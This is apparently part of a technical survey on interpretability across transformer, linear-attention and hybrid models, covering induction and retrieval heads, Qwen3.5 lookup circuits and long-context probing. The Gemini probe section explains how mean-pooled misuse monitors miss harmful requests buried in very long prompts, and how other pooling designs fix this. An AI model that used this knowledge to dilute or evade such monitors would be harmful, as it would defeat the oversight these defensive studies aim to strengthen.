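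where $z_{ij}$ is the head's usual score for token $j$. The model discards the share that goes to $s$ without rescaling the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, so the weights on real tokens can sum to much less than one. This doesn't reliably remove the old habit. When MiniMax's developers tried such a sink, some heads used it while others still put substantial weight on the first token, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026).

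Small models are poor proxies for this change. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) added the gate to small, briefly trained models, and the sink's share of attention fell only from 0.316 to 0.261. This result is inconclusive because the share ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across ungated models that differed only in their random seed. In larger models, the gates remove sinks by closing, but the gates in these small models hadn't learned to close.

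An explanation of the attention sink in one model may not apply to another model that also has a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts, including a learned query bias and the first feed-forward layer's response to the position encoding. Models that lack any one of these parts still form sinks, presumably through other circuits.

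### Checks before naming a head

Before calling something an induction head in a new model, a researcher should write down how far back it needs to copy and list the layers that can reach that far. For 1,000 tokens, the list varies widely. It includes *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model with 7 billion parameters, as an extreme case:

| Model | Layers that reach 1,000 tokens back | What they read at that distance |
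|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | every token, though 13 layers stop at 4,096 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 36 | every token |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 of 32 | every token |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | merged entries; 21 layers read only selected ones |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 of 40 | selected merged entries |

Enouen and Galhotra's results support starting with this list. They tested models from the group that varies RoPE, and in every one that mixed windowed and full-range layers, the layer they identified for retrieval was full-range.

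The head search then needs to be repeated in those layers at the relevant distance. The prompt should be longer than any window or selection limit, or a restricted head will look like a full-range one. A separate search with short repeats can find the local induction heads in the windowed layers.

The last check is to remove the candidate heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and compare the drop in performance with that from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from Qwen2.5 models reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B versions to chance at predicting patterned sequences, and the 3B version to only slightly above chance. Removing other heads had little effect.

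Removing only a few heads can be misleading. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the top five induction heads cut the improvement from repetition by 3.6% to 63.7%. The losses were smallest in the larger GPT-2 models, where other heads compensate, so a small drop is a reason to remove more heads before rejecting the finding. Without the random-head control, even a large drop is weak evidence, because in GPT-Neo removing a large random set of heads from the same layers cut the improvement by 97.1%.

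## Models that mix linear and softmax attention

Researchers find induction heads by reading softmax attention weights. In hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi K3, about three quarters of the attention layers are linear and don't compute these weights, so the search covers only a minority of the layers that move information between tokens.

### A fixed-size state

A softmax head stores a key and a value for every earlier token. A linear-attention head stores a single matrix $S$, its state, and updates it at each token. In the simplest version,

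$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The head uses the first equation to write the token's value into the state under its key, and the second to read the state with the current query. If keys and values each have 128 dimensions, the state has 16,384 numbers, whether the head has processed ten tokens or a million.

The drawback is that stored values interfere with each other when their keys overlap. Suppose the values are single numbers, and the head stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The state becomes (6.2, 1.6). A query equal to the first key then returns 6.2 instead of 5, and a query equal to the second returns 5 instead of 2.

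Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Qwen3.5, reduces this interference by erasing what the state already holds under the new key before it writes:

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$$

The layer uses the current token to compute $\alpha_t$, which fades the whole state, and $\beta_t$, which sets the strength of the write. When both equal 1, the queries in the example return 4.4 and exactly 2. Mamba-2, the linear layer in IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, keeps the additive write and multiplies the old state by one number that depends on the input, so it can fade the whole state but can't erase one entry without affecting the others.

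These layers have no attention pattern to read because they never compute a weight for each earlier token. The state (6.2, 1.6) contains no record of which token contributed what. A researcher who has saved all the keys can work out implied weights. In the simplest version, the weight on token $j$ is $k_j\cdot q_t$. In Gated DeltaNet it is

$$\beta_j\,k_j^\top A_{j+1}A_{j+2}\cdots A_t\,q_t,\qquad A_i=\alpha_i(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top)$$

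so it also depends on every token in between. Implied weights can be negative and needn't sum to one, which makes them a poor substitute for a softmax map.

Patching also works differently in linear layers. In a softmax layer, a researcher can replace the key and value of token 40 while the model processes token 500. In a linear layer, token 40 has by then merged with the other tokens in the state, so the simplest intervention is to replace the whole state. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, work on transformers hasn't addressed how to trace causal effects through updates to the state, or whether the states use superposition.

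### Earlier evidence from recurrent models

Researchers first tried transformer interpretability tools on models with no softmax attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, both recurrent designs. Steering vectors worked, though somewhat less strongly than in transformers. They changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pre-training data. The tuned lens converts each layer's residual stream into a next-token prediction, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Linear probes recovered the correct answer from Mamba models that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob".

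All three tools probably carried over because they use only the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. Paulo and colleagues also steered successfully by adding a vector to the recurrent state, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

SAE features matched almost as well between Pythia and Mamba as between two Pythia models with different seeds. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokeniser and training data. The paper matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between the two Pythia models. Matching features were usually at the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba.

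The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark. Matches for more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. None of the comparisons used untrained models, where single-token features might also match.

The same study compared induction circuits. Mamba uses a short convolution instead of a previous-token head. The convolution mixes each token with the few before it. When token B follows token A, Mamba writes both into layer 17's state at the position after B. The algorithm is much the same as the transformer's, but a researcher who expected the transformer circuit and patched that layer's input to the state only at B would miss this write.

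A more recent study makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which either is, and counted anything above 0.35 as aligned. They based this threshold on the observed overlaps, the highest of which was only 0.41. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38, enough to count as aligned. SAE features are normally much rarer than that, but the 99.98% means little without a random baseline.

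### Gather-and-Aggregate heads

Recurrent models are known to be weak at retrieval, the exact copying of something earlier in the context. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces this weakness to a mechanism called Gather-and-Aggregate, which uses two kinds of head. In a dictionary with lines such as "scallops:84", a Gather head condenses each line into the newline token that ends it. A later Aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these newlines and copies from the one that matches the question.

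To isolate the mechanism, they cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. The model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires it to retrieve the letter of the right option. Removing either head reduced this to about 25%, which is chance, while scores on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%. The uncut model depends less on these two heads, presumably because other heads do similar work. Its accuracy on a 20-entry dictionary fell from 85.6% to 76% without the Gather head and to 62% without the Aggregate head.

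Mamba models learned the same two steps. Bick and colleagues plotted the implied weights of their layers and found them smoother than Llama's, with some weight spread onto neighbouring tokens. The Mamba models also needed more heads to aggregate. In hybrids, aggregation happens in the softmax attention layers. Zamba2-7B combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, and disabling nine of its attention heads at the last position reduced its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%.

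In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) silenced all the attention heads in three hybrids, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and Jamba-Mini 1.6, while the models generated their answers. None of the models could then find a sentence planted in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. But because they removed only attention, their result shows that retrieval needs the softmax heads, not whether those heads need anything from the layers around them.

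### Locating the lookup in Qwen3.5-9B

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested the other half of the question in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and asks for the value of one key. It ends with the start of the reply, such as "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". They used three prompt formats with 100 prompts each.

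The main model studied, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet (linear attention) layers followed by one softmax attention layer. Each run of three linear attention layers is treated as a block, which gives eight blocks.

They first cut the model off after each layer in turn and fed the residual stream directly to the output matrix. Scores on six tests of knowledge rose gradually as they kept more layers. Retrieval stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader, and then jumped to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. The jump shows where the answer first becomes readable, but truncation can't show what the linear layers contribute, because every earlier layer was still in place.

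### Removing blocks and transplanting them

Zeng and colleagues removed the linear attention in a block by setting its output to zero at every position, and kept the feed-forward parts. For transplantation, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They replaced a block's output at the last position of the second prompt with its output at the last position of the first. If the block determines what the model looks up, the model should then answer the first prompt's question.

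| Qwen3.5-9B, main prompt format | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Removal alone would have been misleading about both blocks. Layers 16 to 18 play a part in retrieval, even though the model still answered every question correctly without them. Transplanting their output redirected 97% to 99% of answers in the three formats, while transplanting any other block's output redirected none. Removing them also cut the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 logits (the scores before the softmax). Accuracy didn't fall because softmax layers 23 and 27 also look up the answer, and later linear blocks give them a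 weaker signal of which key to find. When the transplanted block is present, its stronger signal overrides the weaker one.

Removing the first block damages nearly everything, not just retrieval. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 10.6 to 1,059. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval returned to 1.00 and perplexity was 44.7. For this task, then, the first block only has to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use, without moving information between tokens. Zeng and colleagues therefore call it the Encode block.

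An independent study of a smaller model in the same family shows how much layer 0 can distort removal experiments. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity rose 35,200-fold without the 18 linear layers and 82-fold without the six softmax layers. This gap does not by itself show that the linear layers matter far more, because there are three times as many of them and they include layer 0.

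Borobia and colleagues also ran five trials in which they removed six layers at random. Four of the trials gave an average perplexity of about 350, lower than the 625 from removing the six softmax layers. The other trial removed layer 0 and gave 204,370, which raised the average across all five to 41,154, or 66 times the softmax result. They take this higher average as a sign that the model tolerates losing its softmax layers comparatively well, but the comparison reverses without the trial that removed layer 0.

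### Building the query

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the linear block before the reader affects the reader's query at the last position or the keys of the dictionary entries. They ran the model with and without the block, then recombined queries and keys from the two runs. When only the query came from the run without the block, the reader's preference for the right entry, measured in log attention, fell from 5.45 to 1.36, and the reader chose correctly on only about half of the prompts. When only the keys came from that run, the preference fell to 4.80 and the reader still chose correctly every time. The block therefore mainly builds the query, and Zeng and colleagues call it the Address block.

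The information comes from the block's recurrent state. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the state of all three layers from one to the other, and then ran the receiving prompt's own last token. This redirected 99% of answers. They redirected none by copying the states of the first block or of the block before the Address block, or by replacing the Address block's input at the last position. Swapping states avoids a problem that *Physics of Language Models* (2026) raises about linear models, which is that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model failed to store information or failed to read it back.

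The state only has to hold the information briefly, though, because the reply begins "The value of mango is", which repeats the key just before the last position. The experiment doesn't test whether the state could carry the target across thousands of tokens.

The finding about softmax heads therefore holds in this hybrid. A head search would find the reader at layer 19, and its attention map would show it selecting the right entry. The search would miss the part of the circuit that determines which entry the reader selects, because that part is in linear layers, which have no attention maps to inspect. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher would look for this part in earlier attention heads. The Gather-and-Aggregate account has no counterpart to it either.

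Patching one layer at a time would also have missed the Address block's effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Transplanting any single layer of the block redirected none of the answers, while transplanting all three together redirected 99%. In the smaller Granite model, one layer was enough to redirect 93%.

### Swapping blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether another model, a Granite 4.0 hybrid, could use the same computation. They fitted linear maps between its activations and Qwen3.5's and left all the weights unchanged. IBM trained the Granite 4.0 hybrids separately from Qwen3.5, with Mamba-2 in place of Gated DeltaNet and only four softmax layers out of 40.

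Transplanting only a block's output from Qwen3.5-0.8B into the 1B Granite model redirected 98% of answers, and the reverse transplant redirected 91%. The next experiment replaced the receiving model's Address block with the donor's, which had to process the receiver's prompt itself. The table gives the receiver's accuracy, with three controls.

| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Linear map per token | Donor block, linear attention zeroed | Donor block |
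|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The controls make this strong evidence. If the maps or the feed-forward parts had produced the result, the donor block would have scored about as well with its linear attention zeroed. For the first three pairs, the two models' linear layers can replace each other, although their update rules differ.

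The last row is the weak case. Granite 7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the researchers had to run the two blocks in sequence without that layer. They also cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, which reduced its own accuracy to 0.75. The computation therefore transfers easily between models that organise it similarly, but only partly between others. The maps could also affect the result, since Armstrong and colleagues found that the success of such a map depends heavily on the text used to fit it.

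### Six model sizes

The circuit also changes within one family. The figures below appear to be averages over the three prompt formats, which would explain why Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.92 after removal here but 1.00 on the main format. In the last two rows, the researchers removed or transplanted all the Address blocks together.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
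|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9B parameters, one block guides every reader, because the first reader passes the target on to the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, so transplanting a single block can't redirect the answer. Someone who used the 9B model as a proxy and transplanted one block at a time in the 27B model would wrongly conclude that the circuit had disappeared.

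Removal results vary even more. Removing the Address block does severe damage at 0.8B and almost none at 9B. Removing all five at 27B changes nothing, but removing three from the 35B-A3B model cuts accuracy to 0.34. That model is the only MoE model of the six and uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so the result could reflect the MoE layers, the smaller active size or something about its training.

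No one has published this test on a frontier-scale hybrid. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would be the natural next model to test, because it belongs to the same family and has the same three-to-one pattern. The evidence so far also comes from one synthetic task with eight entries, single-token answers and the models' reasoning switched off. Real retrieval involves longer texts, competing passages and answers that the model may paraphrase. Further training could change the result too, since *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning hybrids on written-out reasoning can break their long-range recall.

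### Which heads can be made linear

Developers can also build a hybrid by converting a trained transformer, and they have used interpretability tools to decide which parts to convert. Bick and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had a Mamba-2 layer in place of every attention layer and scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring the original layer 17, which contains two strong Aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one of those heads raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score when restored. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses the same idea as a design rule, finding the retrieval heads by ablation and keeping attention for them.

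Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, a study from Alibaba, mixed the two kinds of attention within each layer of Qwen3-1.7B. For every head, they took a prompt $x$ and a copy $x'$ with a different answer, such as another number of the same length. They replaced the head's output $O$ on $x$ with its output on $x'$ and computed

$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac{m(x)-m(x;\,O\leftarrow O(x'))}{m(x)-m(x')}$$

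where $m$ is the difference in logits between the original answer and the altered one. A score near 1 means that changing this head alone changes the answer, and a score near 0 means that the head is a candidate for conversion.

While patching a head, they held the outputs of all later attention heads fixed. This prevents the kind of compensation by later readers that occurred when Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block. They also traced one step back to score heads that matter only because they feed an important head. On long-context retrieval, this search found nothing new after about two rounds, so the circuit in Qwen3-1.7B is shallow.

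Researchers kept softmax attention for a model's top-ranked heads, replaced the other heads with Gated DeltaNet and retrained the model in stages. With seven linear heads for each softmax head, the resulting hybrid matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for each softmax layer. A version trained on 15 billion tokens improved on the original model by more than 69% at finding planted text in contexts of 512,000 tokens.

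These results support causal scores as a guide to which heads need softmax attention, at least in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They don't show that a converted head still performs its original function, because retraining can shift that function to other parts of the model.

The selection rule also favours a different circuit from the one in Qwen3.5. Tan and colleagues try to keep softmax attention for both the retrieval heads and the heads that supply their input, whereas in Qwen3.5 linear layers supply that input. A hybrid made by conversion may therefore be a poor proxy for one trained as a hybrid from the start, even if both have the same ratio of linear to softmax attention.

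## Very long contexts

Zeng and colleagues traced retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B with a dictionary of eight entries, which is far shorter than the million tokens that several frontier systems accept. Lengthening the prompt does not change the weights, so researchers can often use the proxy to test whether the finding holds in longer contexts before they look at any other model.

### Finding retrieval heads

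When a model answers a question, a retrieval head copies the relevant information from far back in the context. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) explains that researchers identify these heads by their attention to a known target, rather than by their response to repeated tokens, which is how they identify induction heads.

The usual target is a "needle", a sentence planted in a long unrelated text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used three needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions, or about 600 tests per model. As the model wrote its answer, they recorded the token that each head attended to most. A head copied a token if this token lay in the needle and matched the one the model was writing. With $k$ as the needle's tokens and $g_h$ as those that head $h$ copied,

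$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Heads with an average of at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads.

Only 3% to 6% of attention heads qualified as retrieval heads in models from four families. Masking the top 50 cut every model's needle-in-a-haystack score to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

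Llama-2-7B was trained on 4,000-token contexts, and its head scores correlated above 0.8 with those of a version trained further on 80,000-token contexts. This is good evidence that a list of heads from a short-context model stays useful after further training on longer contexts. Mixtral's heads also matched those of Mistral 7B, but its developers probably built it from a copy of Mistral 7B, so this doesn't show that a separately trained MoE model would have similar heads. The correlation between families was below 0.1, but this means little because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

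### Heads that change from token to token

Later work often treated retrieval heads as a short fixed list, although Wu and colleagues had found only 12 heads in the extended Llama-2-7B that were active in every context. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately at each generated token. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier, which the model couldn't have memorised. They compared the heads active at each token with the 20 that scored highest on average, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

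| Model | Heads active per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap with the top 20 | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

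The active heads clearly change from one token to the next, but in Llama-3.1-8B they seem to come from a larger fixed pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues argue that there is no such pool, because the overlap in that model falls to 0.1236 when the list grows to 100 heads. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. A value of 0.1236 means that on average at least 12.4 of the 13 were on it.

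The masking experiment needs a similar adjustment. At each step, the researchers ran the model, masked the heads that were copying and ran the step again. This nearly eliminated retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, while masking the same number of heads from the top of the average ranking did less damage. But some of those top-ranked heads weren't copying at that step, so masking them would matter less. Masking all 100 heads in the pool, with 100 random heads as a control, would test whether the pool is sufficient.

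Choosing heads afresh at each step gave mixed results in a question-answering test that used five heads to select the passages available to the model. Exact-match accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.456 with heads chosen at each step and 0.398 with a fixed five. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads were more accurate, at 0.428 compared with 0.384. The difference in the other three models was at most 0.016.

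The copying criterion also misses heads that help a model paraphrase or reason over a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored heads by how much their output contributes to the answer. They tested the heads on questions whose answers the model can't simply copy, using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Ablating their top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut the score from 0.401 to 0, while ablating the top 50 from the best attention-based method cut it to 0.292. The model still did arithmetic and recalled memorised facts at its normal level, so the ablation hadn't simply broken it.

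A short list of copying heads from a proxy is therefore likely to be incomplete, even for the proxy. As with induction heads, if masking such a list in a larger model has little effect, researchers have reason to mask more heads and try a second scoring method before attributing the result to the architecture.

### Probes on million-token prompts in Gemini

The best long-context evidence on probes comes from a closed frontier system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had 3,175 prompts, nearly all single short requests. For the long tests, they combined requests with code repositories and placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged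 more than 900,000 tokens.

These probes give every token a score and then pool the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest design takes the mean:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 300-token prompt, the mean score is 1, so the probe flags the prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.999, although the request's tokens score the same as before.

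An attention probe gives relevant tokens more weight by replacing the plain mean with a softmax-weighted one, but this has limited benefit in long prompts. For the 100 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight, their score before the softmax must exceed that of the other tokens by $\ln 2\approx0.7$ in the short prompt and by $\ln 8{,}999\approx9.1$ in the long one. Training only on short prompts does not require the probe to learn such a large difference.

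| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

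The short and long tests used the same model, so MoE layers, image training and reinforcement learning can't explain the difference in their results. The third row suggests that pooling can explain it. That probe was trained in the same way as the first and differed only in how it combined token scores, but its miss rate was 1.7% instead of 99.1%. Some of that improvement probably came from flagging longer inputs more readily, whether harmful or not. False alarms hardly changed on ordinary short prompts but rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on harmless long prompts and from 8% to 75% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

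Causal attention provides another argument that the direction was intact and that averaging hid it. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so when the request comes first, the code after it can't change the request's activations. Yet the mean probe missed 99.1% of attacks across all three placements, so it must have missed nearly all of the attacks that put the request first.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because longer prompts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless window in a million crossed the threshold by chance, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts would trigger one. One design that takes a separate maximum for each of 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

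The window probe avoids most of this by averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, reached a similar result. But its search used some long prompts for validation, so the result doesn't clearly show generalisation from short prompts to long ones. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

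The exact figures for the repaired probes are less reliable than the large differences. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, in which case 3.0% and 4.8% differ by only four prompts. They also depend on the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight when setting thresholds, and the window probe then missed 10% of long attacks and AlphaEvolve's design missed 30%.

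The ordinary attention probe ranked first on open datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where training and test prompts came from the same distribution. A developer who relied on that ranking as a proxy for Gemini would have chosen a design that misses 88% of long attacks in Gemini. Adding longer prompts to the Gemma test, up to Gemma's 8,192-token limit, might have given some warning.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

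Code repositories have little to do with whether a request is harmful. When the earlier text bears directly on the concept a direction represents, the direction can stop working after a few turns. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with the answers already filled in, recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers. The data used to fit the direction included prompts that told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would track the facts and not just the answer the model was likely to give.

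They then replayed conversations and measured the margin

$$\sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the probe scores false answers as more factual than true ones. In one conversation the model claimed to be conscious, and in another it described the powers of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

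The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the margin swung back and forth each time it switched sides. A science-fiction story on a similar topic had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction follows the role the model is playing, which fits these results better than a lasting change in what the model knows would. Steering with the same vector also had opposite effects at different points in some conversations.

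The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version. Someone who checked a truthfulness probe only in the 4B model would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it was also stable in the 27B model. The study covers few conversations, and its evidence from a second model family, Qwen3 14B, comes only from a simpler test. The researchers fitted the direction on plain prompts only, then told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth. The direction reversed in Gemma, and Qwen3 14B showed a similar pattern. They couldn't repeat the conversation experiments in Qwen3 14B because it answered the harder questions unreliably even without a conversation.

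These conversations were far shorter than 100,000 tokens, so length didn't cause the flips. In Gemini, the signal was still readable after hundreds of thousands of tokens of unrelated code. The two studies differ in model and concept, but they suggest that the content of a long context is more likely to disrupt a direction than its length is.

### The cost of attention maps

Attention heads are harder to study at length because a full attention map has $n^2$ entries for $n$ tokens. At two bytes per entry, and with the 34 layers of eight heads in Gemma 3 4B:

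| Tokens | Entries per head | Memory per head | Memory for all 272 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2 MB | 0.5 GB |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 20 GB | 5.4 TB |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 544 TB |

The memory needed to store an attention map grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 100 times as long needs 10,000 times the memory. Leaving out the half of the map that causal attention sets to zero only halves the memory, and sliding windows reduce it only in the layers that use them.

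In normal use, models compute attention in blocks and discard each block, so they don't store the full attention map. Researchers can often avoid storing it too, because many questions concern only a few of its rows. The needle test needs one row for each generated token. For a ten-token answer after 100,000 tokens, those rows take up 2 MB per head, or about 0.5 GB across all heads in Gemma 3 4B.

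Tracing how information moves between all positions requires the whole attention map, or an approximation of it. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) keeps only the map's strongest links. It divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block of queries, it splits the keys into $k$ regions, estimates which parts contain the highest attention scores, discards the rest and halves the remaining regions until $k$ key blocks are left. Memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, and time in proportion to $n\log n$. For 100,000 tokens, with 32-token blocks and $k=64$, it would store 200,000 block positions per head instead of 10 billion entries. It then searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

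This pruning removed 97% to 99% of links in reasoning texts of up to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 90% to 96% in needle tests of up to 20,000 tokens on Gemma 3 1B. Rosser and colleagues say the method suits contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, but their experiments used much shorter ones. Matching two tokens is also a lenient test, since the remaining links might not support the rest of the answer. Under heavy pruning, the model failed to find needles near the end of contexts longer than 8,000 tokens, because later queries have more keys to choose from while $k$ stays the same. The method is therefore better for finding candidate links than for ruling links out.

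### A minimum test

A basic test uses prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, plus the longest the target model will see in use, with the concept placed about 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through. Each combination of length and position needs 200 prompts that contain the concept and 200 matched prompts that don't. The first three lengths then total about 133 million tokens, and the standard error on a 90% detection rate would be about two percentage points for each combination.

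The researcher first applies the original probe unchanged and records both its scores on the concept's own tokens and its pooled score. The researcher then refits the probe at each context length and tests it on separate prompts. Half the prompts should use unrelated filler, and half should use text that discusses or contradicts the concept.

| Result at 100,000 tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
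| Token scores hold, pooled score fails | The pooling rule doesn't suit long prompts |
| Token scores fall, refitting restores them | The direction has moved |
| Token scores fall, refitting doesn't help | The concept is no longer linearly readable at those tokens |
| Failure only with related text | The content of the context changed the representation |
| Many false alarms on prompts without the concept | The threshold or a maximum over tokens doesn't suit the length |

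Adding prompts with the concept at the very start helps check the code. In a causal model, later text can't affect the activations on the concept's tokens, so those scores should match the short-prompt scores almost exactly.

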